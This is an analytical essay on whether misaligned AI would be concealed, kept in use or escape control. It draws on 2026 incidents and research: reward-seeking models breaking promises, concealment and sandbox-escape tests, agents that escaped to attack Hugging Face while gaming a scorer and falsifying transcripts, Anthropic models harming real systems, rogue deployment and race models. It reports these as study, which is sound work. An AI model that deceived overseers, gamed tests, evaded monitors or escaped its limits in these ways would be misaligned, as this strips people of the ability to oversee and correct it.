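The team applied the method to successive versions of OpenAI's o3 model from a training run without safety training. The grader gap tended to grow over training. They then tested honesty with a task that the model could complete only by breaking a promise to its supervisor. According to Apollo Research, a late version broke the promise 87% of the time when the documents implied that the grader rewarded finishing the task, and 9% of the time when they implied it rewarded honesty. The figures for an earlier version were 40% and 24%.

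A developer who saw only the 9% figure might wrongly conclude that the late version was fairly honest, but the model need not have intended to mislead them. Its written reasoning often made the choice explicit, so anyone who read it could have found out. Breaking the promise was deceptive, but it doesn't show that the model was protecting a secret long-term aim. Højmark and colleagues do not try to distinguish models that want the grader's approval for its own sake from models that use it to protect some other objective. *11 open empirical problems in reward seeking* judges that current models are probably of the first kind.

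Even so, a reward-seeker is hard to correct, because training it to behave well may change only its beliefs about what graders want. Højmark and colleagues cite less direct evidence from Anthropic's documentation for Claude Opus 4.8. A monitor of the model's internal activity detected awareness of a grader in about 5% of sampled training episodes, but a model can be aware of a grader without acting to please it.

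### Monitoring and hidden mistakes

If test scores can mislead, overseers have to rely more on watching what a model does and reading its reasoning. AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) defines monitorability as the degree to which people can tell what an AI system is doing and whether it is working as intended. The definition covers mistakes as well as deception. While testing frontier models for AISI before release, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) tracked the properties that make monitoring possible. They report in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* that many are weakening, some faster than they had expected.

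One test measured how hard a mathematics problem a model could solve without writing out its working. According to 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控* (2026), a Chinese news report on the study, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra could solve problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The previous best was about 6 minutes. Whatever a model's aims are, this ability leaves overseers knowing less about its reasoning, because they can't read what it never writes down. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) links the ability to better basic training and some changes in model design, and concludes that written reasoning will become less useful for monitoring as models grow more intelligent.

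Other AISI tests come closer to measuring concealment. Researchers told models to leave certain content out of their written reasoning. Recent models did this better than earlier ones, but struggled to keep it up over very long texts. Researchers also had models try to escape a simulated closed environment while a monitor checked only their actions. In the weakest environment, Claude Mythos 5.2 escaped unnoticed in 45% of its attempts, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. It refused to try in 64% of runs, so it escaped unnoticed in about 16% of runs overall. The version tested had its safeguards turned off. These tests measured what models can do when asked, and 凤凰网 notes that AISI gave no figures for how often models leave things out of their reasoning in ordinary use.

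The disclosed cases are better evidence about deception that nobody requested. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* introduced six reports of unexpected or concerning behaviour from the previous six months. Constantin (2026), in *Not solved*, describes them as cases of models hiding mistakes and making up data. If a model hides a mistake deliberately, it is concealing its conduct, but that is very different from hiding a plan to take power. A model that had learned to please its grader might hide mistakes only because a report of success scores better than a report of failure.

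OpenAI could disclose only the cases it had found, which limits what we can learn from them. Rein (2026), in *AI systems could cover up misbehavior*, judges that current AIs still seem relatively bad at concealing misbehaviour from human reviewers. But even if no AI is scheming, small deceptions can leave developers ignorant of something larger, a model's aims. Developers learn about those aims partly from the model's failures, and they lose that evidence when the model covers up its failures.

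## Whether AI known to be misaligned would stay in use

Developers sometimes find out that a system is misaligned. In the worked example with invented numbers, people kept using a fifth of the systems they knew to be misaligned, and the importance of concealment depended largely on that figure. One argument is that the true figure is high because competition leaves people little choice. Events in 2026 provide mixed evidence for this argument.

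### The argument from competitive pressure

The argument has four premises:

1. The system is useful despite its flaw.
2. Whoever uses it gets most of the benefit and bears only part of the risk.
3. Rivals will use such systems anyway.
4. No authority is both able and willing to stop all of them.

If these premises hold, some people will keep using a system they know to be misaligned, and their competitors will find it hard not to do the same. This can happen without anyone being ignorant or unusually reckless. The premises also don't have to be true of everyone, because one large user may be enough.

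Carlsmith compares misaligned AI to chimpanzees that design vaccines in return for food but would seize power given the chance. Carlsmith thinks people might use them even if they knew or strongly suspected this, because they would be useful. They could help someone win a Senate race, make a billion dollars or gain military dominance, and those who refused their help would lose the election or fall behind. Someone whose parent is dying of cancer may give little weight to a danger that sounds like science fiction.

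The example is most convincing for work that people can check. Doctors can run trials of a vaccine no matter who designed it, but a general can't try out a strategy before the war. Advice that nobody can check loses much of its value once people know that the adviser is untrustworthy. A system known to be misaligned would therefore stay useful mainly in tasks with checkable results, or where it had done well for so long that people had stopped checking.

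Carlsmith uses climate change to show how people can know about a danger and still fail to stop it. Scientists first calculated the greenhouse effect in 1896. Governments discussed it at a high level from the late 1960s, and a scientific consensus began to form in the 1980s, but the problem continued to grow. A power company that burns coal earns the revenue, while the damage is spread over the whole world. Carlsmith admits the comparison is imperfect because an AI disaster could quickly harm the people who caused it, while the harm to emitters is small and comes late.

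A single decision to deploy an AI may add very little risk, but many such decisions together can add a lot. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each of 100 deployments has an independent 0.2% chance of starting a catastrophe. The chance that at least one does is about 18%, even though each decision-maker could truthfully say that their own system was 99.8% safe.

People can mean different things when they say that rivals will do it anyway. A company may fear losing its customers, or believe that stopping would achieve nothing because the same danger would arise elsewhere. It may also believe that its rivals are more careless, so the world is safer if it stays ahead. *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Jacob Coxon, who left Anthropic in September, attributed this last belief to the company's staff. Samuel Marks,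 who leads a safety team there, wrote in a personal capacity that companies keep building because of commercial pressure and fear of less responsible competitors. Even sincere beliefs of this kind can produce a race if several companies each consider themselves the responsible one.

A dispute in early 2026 over how the US military might use AI showed how quickly a rival can step in. Anthropic refused on safety grounds to go along with the Defense Department, which cut its use of Anthropic's models and labelled the company a supply chain risk. According to Axios' *Safety guardrails loosen as AI rivalries grows* (2026), OpenAI announced a deal to supply models for classified networks hours later. OpenAI said it shared many of Anthropic's concerns. Because the dispute was about military use, it is only indirect evidence about misaligned systems.

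A government could change these incentives for companies on its own territory, but it may hesitate if it fears competition from another country's companies. *Gambling with our lives* (Huamani, 2026) notes that the Trump administration has been keen to win the race against Chinese AI companies. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI and Anthropic keep warning about AI risks*, Anthropic has written that without global coordination, companies and governments will have to make hard decisions about safety under competitive and geopolitical pressure.

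### A model of the race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models the effect of competition mathematically, with *n* teams racing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability *c* between 0 and a maximum μ, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). The team with the highest *c* − *s* wins, so a less capable team can make up the difference by skimping on safety. Skimping can outweigh any difference in capability when μ is small, but gains a team very little when μ is large.

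The outcome for everyone depends on the winner's safety level. The winner's AI succeeds with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is enmity. A team with *e* = 0 doesn't care which team succeeds, while a team with *e* = 1 thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Take two teams with *e* = 1 and μ = 1, and suppose that neither knows how capable either team is. Their situations are identical, so they choose the same safety level and each has a 1/2 chance of winning. If one team lowers its safety by a tiny amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε ÷ μ. Winning instead of losing is worth *s* × *e* to it. But in the half of cases where it would have won anyway, it has now made disaster more likely by ε. The extra gain and the extra loss balance when:

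ε × *s* × *e* ÷ μ = ε ÷ *n*, which gives *s* = μ ÷ (*e* × *n*) = 1 ÷ (1 × 2) = 0.5

At any safety level above 0.5, either team would gain by cutting its precautions a little, so both end up at 0.5, with a 50% chance of disaster. This is a Nash equilibrium, meaning that neither team can do better by changing its choice alone. If both chose total safety instead, each would still win half the time, and each team's expected value would double from 0.25 to 0.5.

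The formulas in the paper give these chances of disaster for other cases:

| Case | Nobody knows any team's capability | Each team knows only its own | Everyone knows all of them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, *e* = 1, μ = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| Two teams, less enmity (*e* = 0.5) | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| Two teams, capability matters more (μ = 2) | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Five teams, *e* = 1, μ = 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |

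In this model, more enmity between teams always makes disaster more likely, and adding teams usually does too. Adding teams can reduce the risk when each team knows only its own capability and capability matters a great deal, because a weak and reckless team is then less likely to win. Disaster is least likely when teams know nothing about anyone's capability, including their own, because such knowledge can give them a reason to cut precautions. A team that knows it is weak does so to compensate, and when everyone's capability is public, the leader does so if the runner-up is close behind.

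Each team in the model knows how dangerous its choice is and makes it anyway. How far the model applies to a real catastrophe depends heavily on enmity (*e*), which would reach 1 only if people who would die in the disaster dreaded a rival's success as much as death. Armstrong and colleagues suggest lowering enmity by building trust, sharing technology or merging projects. Their race also happens only once, so no team can become more careful after a frightening accident. The model includes no government that sets a minimum level of safety.

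In the race ending of *AI 2027*, a fictional forecast that Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues published in 2025, an American company finds strong but inconclusive evidence that its best AI is working against it. A Chinese rival is only about two months behind, so the committee in charge votes to keep using the system after some quick fixes. The warning signs disappear, the AI designs a successor that serves its own aims, and AI systems eventually kill humanity. In the other ending, the committee votes to slow down, and people survive.

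The scenario shows that the danger can continue after people discover a scheming AI. It still involves concealment, because the AI hides its aims before the discovery and again after the fixes.

### Why people might stop

One argument that misaligned AI would not stay in use is that unreliable products lose companies money, as the 737 MAX did for Boeing after its crashes. Competition also does not always reduce safety. Carlsmith points out that drug companies compete to be first but do not seem to race to the bottom on safety, possibly because regulation, legal liability and market forces set a high enough minimum standard. AI companies could face similar constraints.

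Carlsmith also expects many misaligned systems to fail while they are still weak enough for people to control, and he calls these failures warning shots. An AI might lie to its developers, break out of a closed test environment or get hold of resources without permission. People could respond by correcting that system and changing the conditions that produced it, creating a corrective feedback loop in which each failure makes the next one less likely. Companies might recall products, legislators might pass laws, and governments might make agreements or ban some kinds of system.

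People have limited or avoided technologies before. Accidents led countries such as the United States to use much less nuclear power, plausibly too little. Fewer countries have nuclear weapons than Carlsmith thinks he would have predicted in 1950. People have avoided cloning humans, mainly for ethical reasons.

None of these cases closely matches the argument from competitive pressure. A country that gave up nuclear power could burn coal or gas, and a country that banned human cloning gave up little money or military strength. Nuclear weapons are a closer match because they give a country an advantage over its rivals. Governments limited the spread of these weapons, but those that already had them mostly kept them, partly because their rivals had them too, even though they knew a war could be catastrophic. If AI followed that precedent, fewer organisations would have dangerous systems, but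 the ones that did would be very reluctant to give them up.

Carlsmith doubts that warning shots would be enough. As with the investment firm's AI, correcting a system may change only the behaviour people noticed. More capable systems may also give fewer warnings because they can better predict what people will detect. Even if every reasonably cautious organisation knew that existing systems would seek power in some realistic situations, others could keep using them and put the cautious ones under pressure to do the same.

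Warnings are more likely to work if a safe system costs little more than a dangerous one and performs nearly as well. Researchers call the extra expense or lost performance an alignment tax. Anyone who accepts a high alignment tax is at a disadvantage unless the authorities make everyone accept it.

### The Hugging Face incident

A warning shot of this kind occurred in July 2026. OpenAI was testing how well several models could exploit weaknesses in software, and had placed them in sandboxes without internet access. AI agents running on these models got out and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) traces most of the activity to a research model that the company had never meant to release.

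The agents were supposed to work separately, but they all used the same internal service for installing software, and some found they could leave messages there for one another. OpenAI invited staff from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, and from the safety group Redwood Research to investigate. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) estimates that about 1,200 agents used the message board and sent more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them took part in the attack. The investigators relied heavily on AI to read the transcripts, and warn that the AI was often unreliable.

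The agents were mostly trying to cheat on their test. Many had tasks that were impossible to complete as intended. They soon worked out how to produce the required answers, but believed that the automated scorer would also check how they had got them. They attacked Hugging Face largely to learn how the scorer worked, but gained nothing from the attack because OpenAI's scorer did not check their methods.

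Much of this misalignment was visible. Agents joined the attack even though they acknowledged in their written reasoning that it was outside their task, and a few refused because they judged it unethical. Agents also attempted some concealment by looking for ways to falsify their own transcripts, and METR found small falsifications in about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated.

OpenAI failed to stop the agents mainly because the people in charge didn't understand what was happening. An agent left the first message on 12 May. In late May, an internal team noticed message-board activity and forbidden internet access, but the leaders who dealt with an outage of the shared service in July did not realise what the agents had been doing. They had the service rebuilt, and the tests resumed. OpenAI had monitors that read models' reasoning but was not running them on these tests. It later found that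 they would have raised an alarm more than a day before the break-in. A security alert led staff to the agents on 19 July, and OpenAI began stopping the tests the same day.

The agents therefore had 68 days from the first message until the company responded, but the company knowingly tolerated their misbehaviour for very little of that time. This supports the view that people act quickly against misbehaviour once they understand it. It also suggests that they can be slow to understand it, since a team had seen some of the evidence almost eight weeks earlier.

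Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that a group of similarly misaligned but more capable agents could have caused catastrophic damage. He worries that within 6 to 12 months such a group might take over the internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. He urges every leading AI company to act as if the incident had happened to it.

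His inference depends on AI abilities growing faster than people can correct the misalignment. Even if they do, damage of hundreds of billions of dollars would be below the trillion-dollar threshold in Carlsmith's fourth premise, and Carlsmith considered that threshold far short of humans losing control. But the incident undermines one reason for calm, the idea that a misaligned system has to be a brilliant schemer before it can do serious harm, because these agents were cheating on a test and often said so in their reasoning.

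### Pauses, restrictions and pressure to continue

Fortune (2026) reported in August that OpenAI had paused AI training for two weeks after the incident. OpenAI's own statement, *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), confirms a narrower pause. For two weeks, the company stopped reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for deployment. It also put its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold while smaller runs continued, and that largest run was still on hold on 26 August. Two days later, according to Nolan, OpenAI began training a model significantly more powerful than Astra, then its most capable model. Both accounts can be true, because reinforcement learning normally comes late in a model's training.

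OpenAI wrote that the pause brought "great cost and delays" to its research, and estimated that its new monitoring uses about 20% as much computing power as the activity it monitors. This is an alignment tax, and a rival that skipped the monitoring could use that computing power for something else.

OpenAI also held back Astra itself because it could not rule out that the model had dangerous hacking abilities. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) suggests that no leading AI company had previously slowed one of its own models for this reason. The delay was short. In early September, OpenAI announced that it would soon release Astra broadly, although the model had reached the company's "critical" threshold for hacking. According to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026), only trusted testers would at first get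 its strongest hacking abilities. The restriction addressed abilities that people could misuse even if the model's aims were good, but it shows that a company will give up some sales for safety.

There is also evidence that commitments weaken under pressure. Anthropic had promised to pause training if its models became too capable for it to control, but Axios reports that the company withdrew this promise in February 2026. Both companies were preparing to go public, which gave them another reason to keep releasing products.

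Restricting releases doesn't take a model out of use, because an internal model can still write code, run experiments and help build its successor. In *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, an Axios report based on more than two dozen sources, Mills (2026) writes that some employees doubt their companies can ever safely release their strongest models. They told Mills that these models were hard or impossible to control in internal tests. Staff were debating whether to keep such models inside the companies or to stop training new ones. An Anthropic spokesperson told Mills that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe."

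Employees also told Mills that they feared executives would choose profit over safety. These employees were anonymous and were predicting decisions that the executives had not yet made. OpenAI responded by citing new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic cited a recent model whose training it had delayed to improve security, and said it might hold back even if doing so hurt the company.

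Nolan reports that more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies signed a July letter calling for tools to deliberately slow automated AI development. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, favoured both voluntary slowing and binding rules for all companies. These appeals fit the race model well, because a team that would lose by slowing down alone can sincerely want an agreement that slows everyone.

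Amodei's September plan is an attempt at such an agreement. It starts with embedded evaluators, outside experts who work inside an AI company with access like its employees'. Next, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits to the speed of progress. Finally, governments would seek agreements with authoritarian countries. Amodei reports in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that evaluators have begun work at Anthropic, and that the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement with AI companies, calls for similar steps across the industry.

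The political scientist Dave Karpf thinks this relies too much on the industry's goodwill. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), he argues that supervisors inside banks are effective because the government requires them and can impose heavy fines. Evaluators without that backing might hope for a well-paid job at the company they are judging, or lack the resources to challenge it. He compares them to Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that audited Enron before Enron's collapse.

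Even if Karpf is right, voluntary evaluators can still help. OpenAI's staff missed the meaning of what they saw in May, and outsiders might have understood the same evidence. But evaluators without power over the company cannot make it stop using a system it wants to keep. In November, Amodei proposed legislation that would require risk assessments, testing and embedded evaluators, and would limit how fast AI can improve itself. He still rejects a general pause, partly because he thinks authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. This is a form of the claim that rivals will do it anyway, though he adds that Anthropic would stop if it believed nobody could build AI safely.

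### Small faults and a known danger of catastrophe

The clearest evidence that AI known to be misaligned stays in use involves small faults. The UK's AI Security Institute recorded 19 unauthorised actions by OpenAI and Anthropic models during hacking tests, including attempts to create fake online identities and to insert malicious code into a public software project. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) reports that most of them came from Anthropic's Mythos 5. Within days, Anthropic published a risk report describing "heavy" use of Mythos 5 inside the company for programming and other work, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). OpenAI also kept offering its models after publishing its six reports of misbehaviour in September.

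Keeping such systems in use can be reasonable, because the likely harm is limited and the developers can add protections. OpenAI found that its models' tendency to attack computer infrastructure in the July tests could fall by a factor of more than 100 with the instructions and software it uses in ChatGPT. Employers similarly keep staff who sometimes cut corners, and supervise them more closely. This doesn't show that the same companies would keep a system they expected to kill them.

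Some people in the industry accept a risk of catastrophe from AI as a whole. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, wrote in September that he puts the chance of AI killing all humans within a decade above 10%. Nolan quotes him as adding that the company has no plan yet for aligning superintelligence. He and his colleagues still work there. But his estimate covers every AI system that anyone might build in ten years. Switching off one suspicious model sacrifices much less than giving up the technology, so people who accept the general risk might still refuse to run that model.

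No case from 2026 shows a company continuing to use a system that it believed would probably try to disempower humanity. The harder cases are likely to be those where developers only suspect this. Suppose, with invented numbers, that developers think there is a 1% chance that their model is waiting for an opportunity to take power. They then catch it cheating in a way that is five times as likely in a model with such a plan as in one without. The probability rises only to about 5%. Some developers would shut the model down at that point. Others would correct the cheating, add monitoring and keep using the model, and they would usually be right that it had no such plan.

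If many companies had to decide whether to keep using models they had good reason to suspect, some would wrongly keep them. Companies will accept a higher risk of disaster when they face competition or depend on a model for work that nobody else can do. People who would switch off an obvious threat at once might therefore keep using a suspected one for months, and what it could do in that time depends on how much access it has.

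## Whether AI has to escape its developer's control

In the takeover story, the AI has to escape because it can do little harm from inside its developer's computers and because the developer could switch it off there. Both reasons depend on people giving the AI little access. An AI that already runs a country's payment system can affect the outside world without escaping, and switching it off would hurt the people deciding whether to do so.

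### Kinds of escape

An AI escapes when it starts running or acting where its developer has not authorised it and cannot readily stop it. The clearest case is an AI that copies itself to computers its developer doesn't control, as the investment firm's AI did when it rented servers under a false name. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes an extreme form called rogue replication, in which agents copy themselves, obtain computing power and evade shutdown until they form a self-sustaining population that nobody can shut down.

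An AI can also run without authorisation on the developer's own machines. Redwood Research's *AI catastrophes and rogue deployments* uses the term "rogue deployment" for any use of a model without the developer's safety measures, whether outside the company or inside its data centre. The developer can shut down an internal rogue deployment more reliably than an external one because it knows where the data centre is, though shutting down the whole data centre would be expensive. An internal one may be harder to prevent, because a company can limit how much data leaves the building, but an AI that does research there may need access to the model and to computing power. People can also start rogue deployments, for example by stealing a model, so an AI can leave its developer's control without trying to.

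METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) assessed the danger of rogue deployments, in which agents run autonomously without people's knowledge, at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), agents inside AI companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a minimal rogue deployment. Starting one is much easier than keeping it going while the company is looking for it.

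Sometimes an AI reaches the outside world because a person made a mistake, such as leaving a test machine connected to the internet. The AI may then act where nobody authorised it to, but its developer can still stop it as soon as someone notices.

An AI can misuse authority that people deliberately gave it without escaping their control. For example, a company might let an AI make payments, and the AI might send money to the wrong people. Better computer security makes it harder for an AI to copy itself, but does not restrict payments it has permission to make.

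### Anthropic's test incidents

After OpenAI's models escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, Anthropic searched its own records for similar cases. Its report *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes three among 141,006 test runs. Anthropic found a fourth in August, and a wider search of about 481 million transcripts found nothing else as serious.

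All four happened in hacking tests built by the same outside partner. The instructions told Anthropic's model, Claude, that it was in a simulation without internet access. Because of a misunderstanding between the two companies, the test machines did have internet access, and Claude broke into the systems of real organisations.

The models reacted differently to signs that their targets were real. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that it was attacking a real company but assumed the company was part of the exercise. Claude Mythos 5 released harmful software that ran on 15 outside systems, while repeatedly writing that its surroundings were simulated. A research model eventually concluded that its target was real and stopped. That may have been luck, because it usually continued the attack when Anthropic reran the test from earlier points.

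Anthropic at first thought the incidents were closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. Since September, it has considered the models' conduct misaligned, because they tended to explain away evidence that the internet was real and were willing to cause harm to complete a task. When researchers edited the Mythos 5 transcript to make the real internet easier to recognise, the model still attacked, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. But Anthropic found no attempt to hide anything or to coordinate with other agents, and no goal beyond the assigned task. None of the models in the first three incidents had copied itself elsewhere or deliberately tried to get out.

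These incidents show that misaligned conduct can reach real systems without the AI escaping. They also show that a mistake of this kind does little to help an AI that wants lasting power. Each run lasted about 10 to 34 hours, and Anthropic stopped all its hacking tests on the day it saw the problem. Until then, the models had gone uninterrupted only because nobody had looked. The fourth incident happened in January and went unnoticed until August.

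Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) says that testers at the UK AI Security Institute deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access for hacking tests, in which it also took unauthorised actions. People had granted the access but not the actions, so a single incident can be partly an escape and partly a use of granted authority.

### Degrees of lost control

People use the phrase "loss of control" for anything from an AI ignoring an instruction to the end of humanity. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), at Apollo Research, sort such events by their severity (how many people they affect, and how badly) and their persistence (how hard it is to stop the harm). They distinguish three degrees:

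- **Deviation** causes some harm or inconvenience but is fairly easy to contain. A coding AI that deleted a company's database after being told to change nothing is an example.
- **Bounded loss of control** causes great damage and is difficult but possible to contain. An AI might escalate a military conflict until two countries bomb each other.
- **Strict loss of control** is maximally severe and permanent, as human extinction would be.

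The line between deviation and bounded loss of control is about $1.4 billion of damage, a figure adapted from a US government threshold for national emergencies. Among 130 works on AI risk, Stix and colleagues found only 12 scenarios with enough detail to estimate the damage. Eight of these were bounded loss of control and four were strict. Anthropic's incidents would almost certainly count as deviations.

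Stix and colleagues use the same estimate of economic damage for severity and persistence, so their graph can't distinguish a terrible but brief disaster from a milder one that lasts for years. They also exclude human disempowerment because they consider it too uncertain, so their scale has no place for a future in which people are prosperous but permanently powerless.

These degrees measure harm, and an AI can reach any of them without escaping. If an AI copies itself to an outside server and engineers delete the copy that afternoon, the event counts as a deviation. An AI that starts a war through a command system it has permission to use causes at least a bounded loss of control.

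### What an escape would supply

Escaping would let an AI that wanted to take power affect things outside its developer's computers and acquire resources such as money and computing power. It would also make the AI harder to shut down, partly because its overseers could no longer see what it was doing.

Redwood Research gives a good reason to think this protection matters. Unless an AI is far more capable than people, it would probably have to take many actions to cause a catastrophe. If it never escapes, the safety measures stay in place throughout, and the developer's monitoring could catch any of those actions. Starting a rogue deployment may take only a few actions, and the AI is no longer monitored afterwards.

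But monitoring helps only if people can recognise harmful actions. Redwood Research imagines an AI whose assigned job is to write intelligence analyses for the CIA. In those analyses, it introduces carefully chosen errors, each too subtle to notice, until the agency recommends a foolish war.

People can give an AI reach and resources themselves. Stix and colleagues distinguish an AI's affordances, its means of acting on the world, from its permissions, which determine what it may do with them. For example, an AI might be able to open a social media site but have permission only to read it. A company that wants an AI to run part of its business has to provide both. Stix and colleagues also describe a "state of vulnerability", in which a capable AI has or could get enough access to cause a loss of control if it were misaligned or malfunctioned. An AI could create this state by breaking through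 its restrictions, but people could also create it by misjudging the system or trying to keep up with competitors.

Stix and colleagues think that a society in this state would eventually lose control, because nobody could guarantee that every system would always work properly. That conclusion depends on how the risk changes over time. A constant 1% risk each year adds up to about 63% over a century. If people learned enough to halve that risk every year, the total would never exceed 2%.

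Research on loss of control often focuses on AI that resists its overseers. The International AI Safety Report, a government-backed review of the science, distinguishes active loss of control, in which AI systems circumvent or oppose human oversight, from passive loss of control, in which people delegate important decisions to AI systems because of competition or strong trust. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) adopts this distinction but assesses only the active kind, so its evidence on abilities such as self-replication has little bearing on the passive kind.

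*A Behavioural Framework for Predicting and Understanding Loss of Control* (2026) scores an AI's motives, its capabilities and the weakening of human control, then multiplies the three scores, so a low score on any of them lowers the overall score. The control score measures behaviour such as deception and sabotage of oversight. A misaligned AI that did none of this would therefore get a low overall score even if a government had put it in charge of the army. That may be reasonable for a test of the model itself, but it can't show how dangerous the model would be in a particular job.

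### "Takeover Not Required"

Duncan Sabien's *Takeover Not Required* argues that AI will not have to seize important systems because people will willingly put it in charge of them. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) published the essay in a series whose pieces represent only their authors' views.

People generally use the best AI system they can find or afford, and connect it to whatever it can improve. A system able to threaten all of humanity would almost by definition be the most capable one around, so it would probably be running many parts of the economy by the time it became dangerous.

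This conclusion assumes that people widely deploy a system before it becomes dangerous. A model might instead become dangerous while its developer was still using it only internally, when it would have access to AI research but not to banks or power stations. Sabien also accepts that different models might remain best at different tasks, although each leading company is trying to build a single system that is best at everything. If the work stayed divided among many unrelated models, none of them would hold most of the authority.

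To explain why people would stop supervising AI, Sabien imagines two investment firms with equally good trading systems. One employs a team to examine and understand every recommendation before acting on it, while the other follows its AI blindly. Once such systems reliably outperform human traders, the second firm makes far more money because it can carry out hundreds or thousands more trades a day.

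The AI in the example is reliable by assumption, but the first firm is paying its team to check whether it is. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the unsupervised firm makes $50 million in a normal year but has a 5% chance each year of losing $1 billion. It loses money on average, but it has about a 60% chance of going ten years without a disaster, during which it would look like the better-run firm. Competition can therefore reward unsupervised AI even when supervision is worth its cost. Firms have cheaper options than examining every trade, such as checking a sample and capping the amount the AI can risk.

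Sabien then argues that people will find it hard to take authority back. If an AI allows a hospital to save 200 lives a week instead of 100, removing it means letting 100 more patients die every week. Each more capable system soon becomes too important to give up, so switching off the latest one would do more and more harm. Experts will disagree about whether it is dangerous, and no institution is trusted widely enough around the world to settle the question.

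### Dependence and the cost of shutdown

As a historical example, Sabien says that when Thomas Edison died in 1931, the US government briefly considered cutting off the whole country's electricity for two minutes as a tribute, but critics objected that this would cost tens of millions of dollars and endanger lives.

In *Statement on a National Tribute to Thomas Alva Edison*, President Herbert Hoover (1931) responded to a suggestion to turn off the current at the generating plants. After making inquiries, he asked people to put out their lights for one minute instead. The only reason he gave was that turning off the current would be "a great peril to life", because fire protection, water supplies, lifts and hospitals all depended on electricity.

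The statement is good evidence that dependence can make even a very short shutdown unacceptable. It is weaker evidence about an emergency, because a tribute was not worth anyone's life, while preventing human extinction would justify great sacrifices. Sabien replies that people would first have to agree that the threat was real. He cites a 2003 blackout in the north-eastern United States that may have killed as many as 90 people, and power failures in Texas in 2021 that he says killed about 700. Anyone proposing a large shutdown would be asking the public to accept harm on that scale because of a disputed prediction.

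Hoover's solution also suggests a way out, since people turned off their lights while the water pumps and hospitals kept running. Similarly, people who distrust one AI might replace it without giving up AI altogether. Sabien himself notes that AI is making it cheaper to switch systems. If the hospital's previous model saved 190 lives a week, going back to it would mean 10 more deaths a week, not 100.

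Dependence on a particular AI protects it from shutdown only when the alternatives are much worse, take too long to install or have the same flaw. A shared flaw is plausible if companies train their models in similar ways. The protection is stronger if people have also lost the ability to do the work themselves. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) counts it as a loss of control when people depend on AI for so long that they lose survival skills or control over infrastructure, or can no longer agree to switch the systems off. Such dependence would protect an AI from shutdown even if it had not escaped or resisted anyone.

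### How far authority can be limited

An AI working with authority it was granted faces limits that an escaped AI would not. An employer can give an AI one job and a spending cap, divide important powers among several systems and people, and withdraw permission when something goes wrong. How well these limits work depends on the job.

These safeguards work best for an AI trading system. It can lose a great deal of money before anyone reacts, but the firm can cap its trades, and an exchange can halt trading. If the firm disconnects the system, other firms keep trading. To turn its position into lasting power, the AI would have to spend money on things unrelated to trading, such as weapons or its own computers. That would exceed its authority and give people another chance to notice.

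A power grid is harder to take back from an AI because everyone needs it all the time. Stix and colleagues class such infrastructure as high-stakes because failures in a complex system can spread before people have time to respond. In one of their scenarios, an AI locks administrators out of critical systems. People take the systems offline, but recovery is slow. The outcome depends partly on whether operators still have staff who can run the grid by hand. Even a long blackout that killed many people would not by itself end human control, and an AI that caused one might cut off its own electricity.

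The limits are weakest in a military command. An AI there could have direct access to force, which the other two systems lack. Armies divide authority among many officers and can require a person to approve each attack, but approval may become a formality if the enemy's systems act within seconds. Withdrawing the AI during a war could mean losing it. If the AI also controls the forces that would carry out an order against it, no one may be able to revoke its authority. Stix and colleagues would rule out some uses whatever their benefits, including direct control of nuclear weapons.

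Dividing authority also protects people less when copies of the same model hold all the positions. A bank, a grid operator and an army might each grant its AI only limited powers, but copies with the same unintended aims could use those powers together. Sabien's argument is strongest if one model is the best choice for nearly every job.

In the four-step example with invented numbers, half of the misaligned systems that concealed their aims escaped, which led to a 3% risk of catastrophe. If one in ten of those that didn't escape had enough authority to be just as dangerous without escaping, they would add 0.3 percentage points to the risk, and about 91% of these catastrophes would still involve escape. If half of those that didn't escape had that much authority, they would add 1.5 points, and the share involving escape would fall to about 67%.

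### AI's authority in late 2026

The number of people using AI is a poor measure of how much authority it has in business. Bengio, Clare and colleagues estimated in *International AI Safety Report 2026* (February 2026) that at least 700 million people used leading AI systems every week, though adoption probably remained below 10% across much of Africa, Asia and Latin America. Many of those users only ask questions. Agents have more authority when they can spend money or change a company's software, and they sometimes exceed the authority they are given. Stix and colleagues mention a shopping agent that bought something when its user had asked it only to find the cheapest option.

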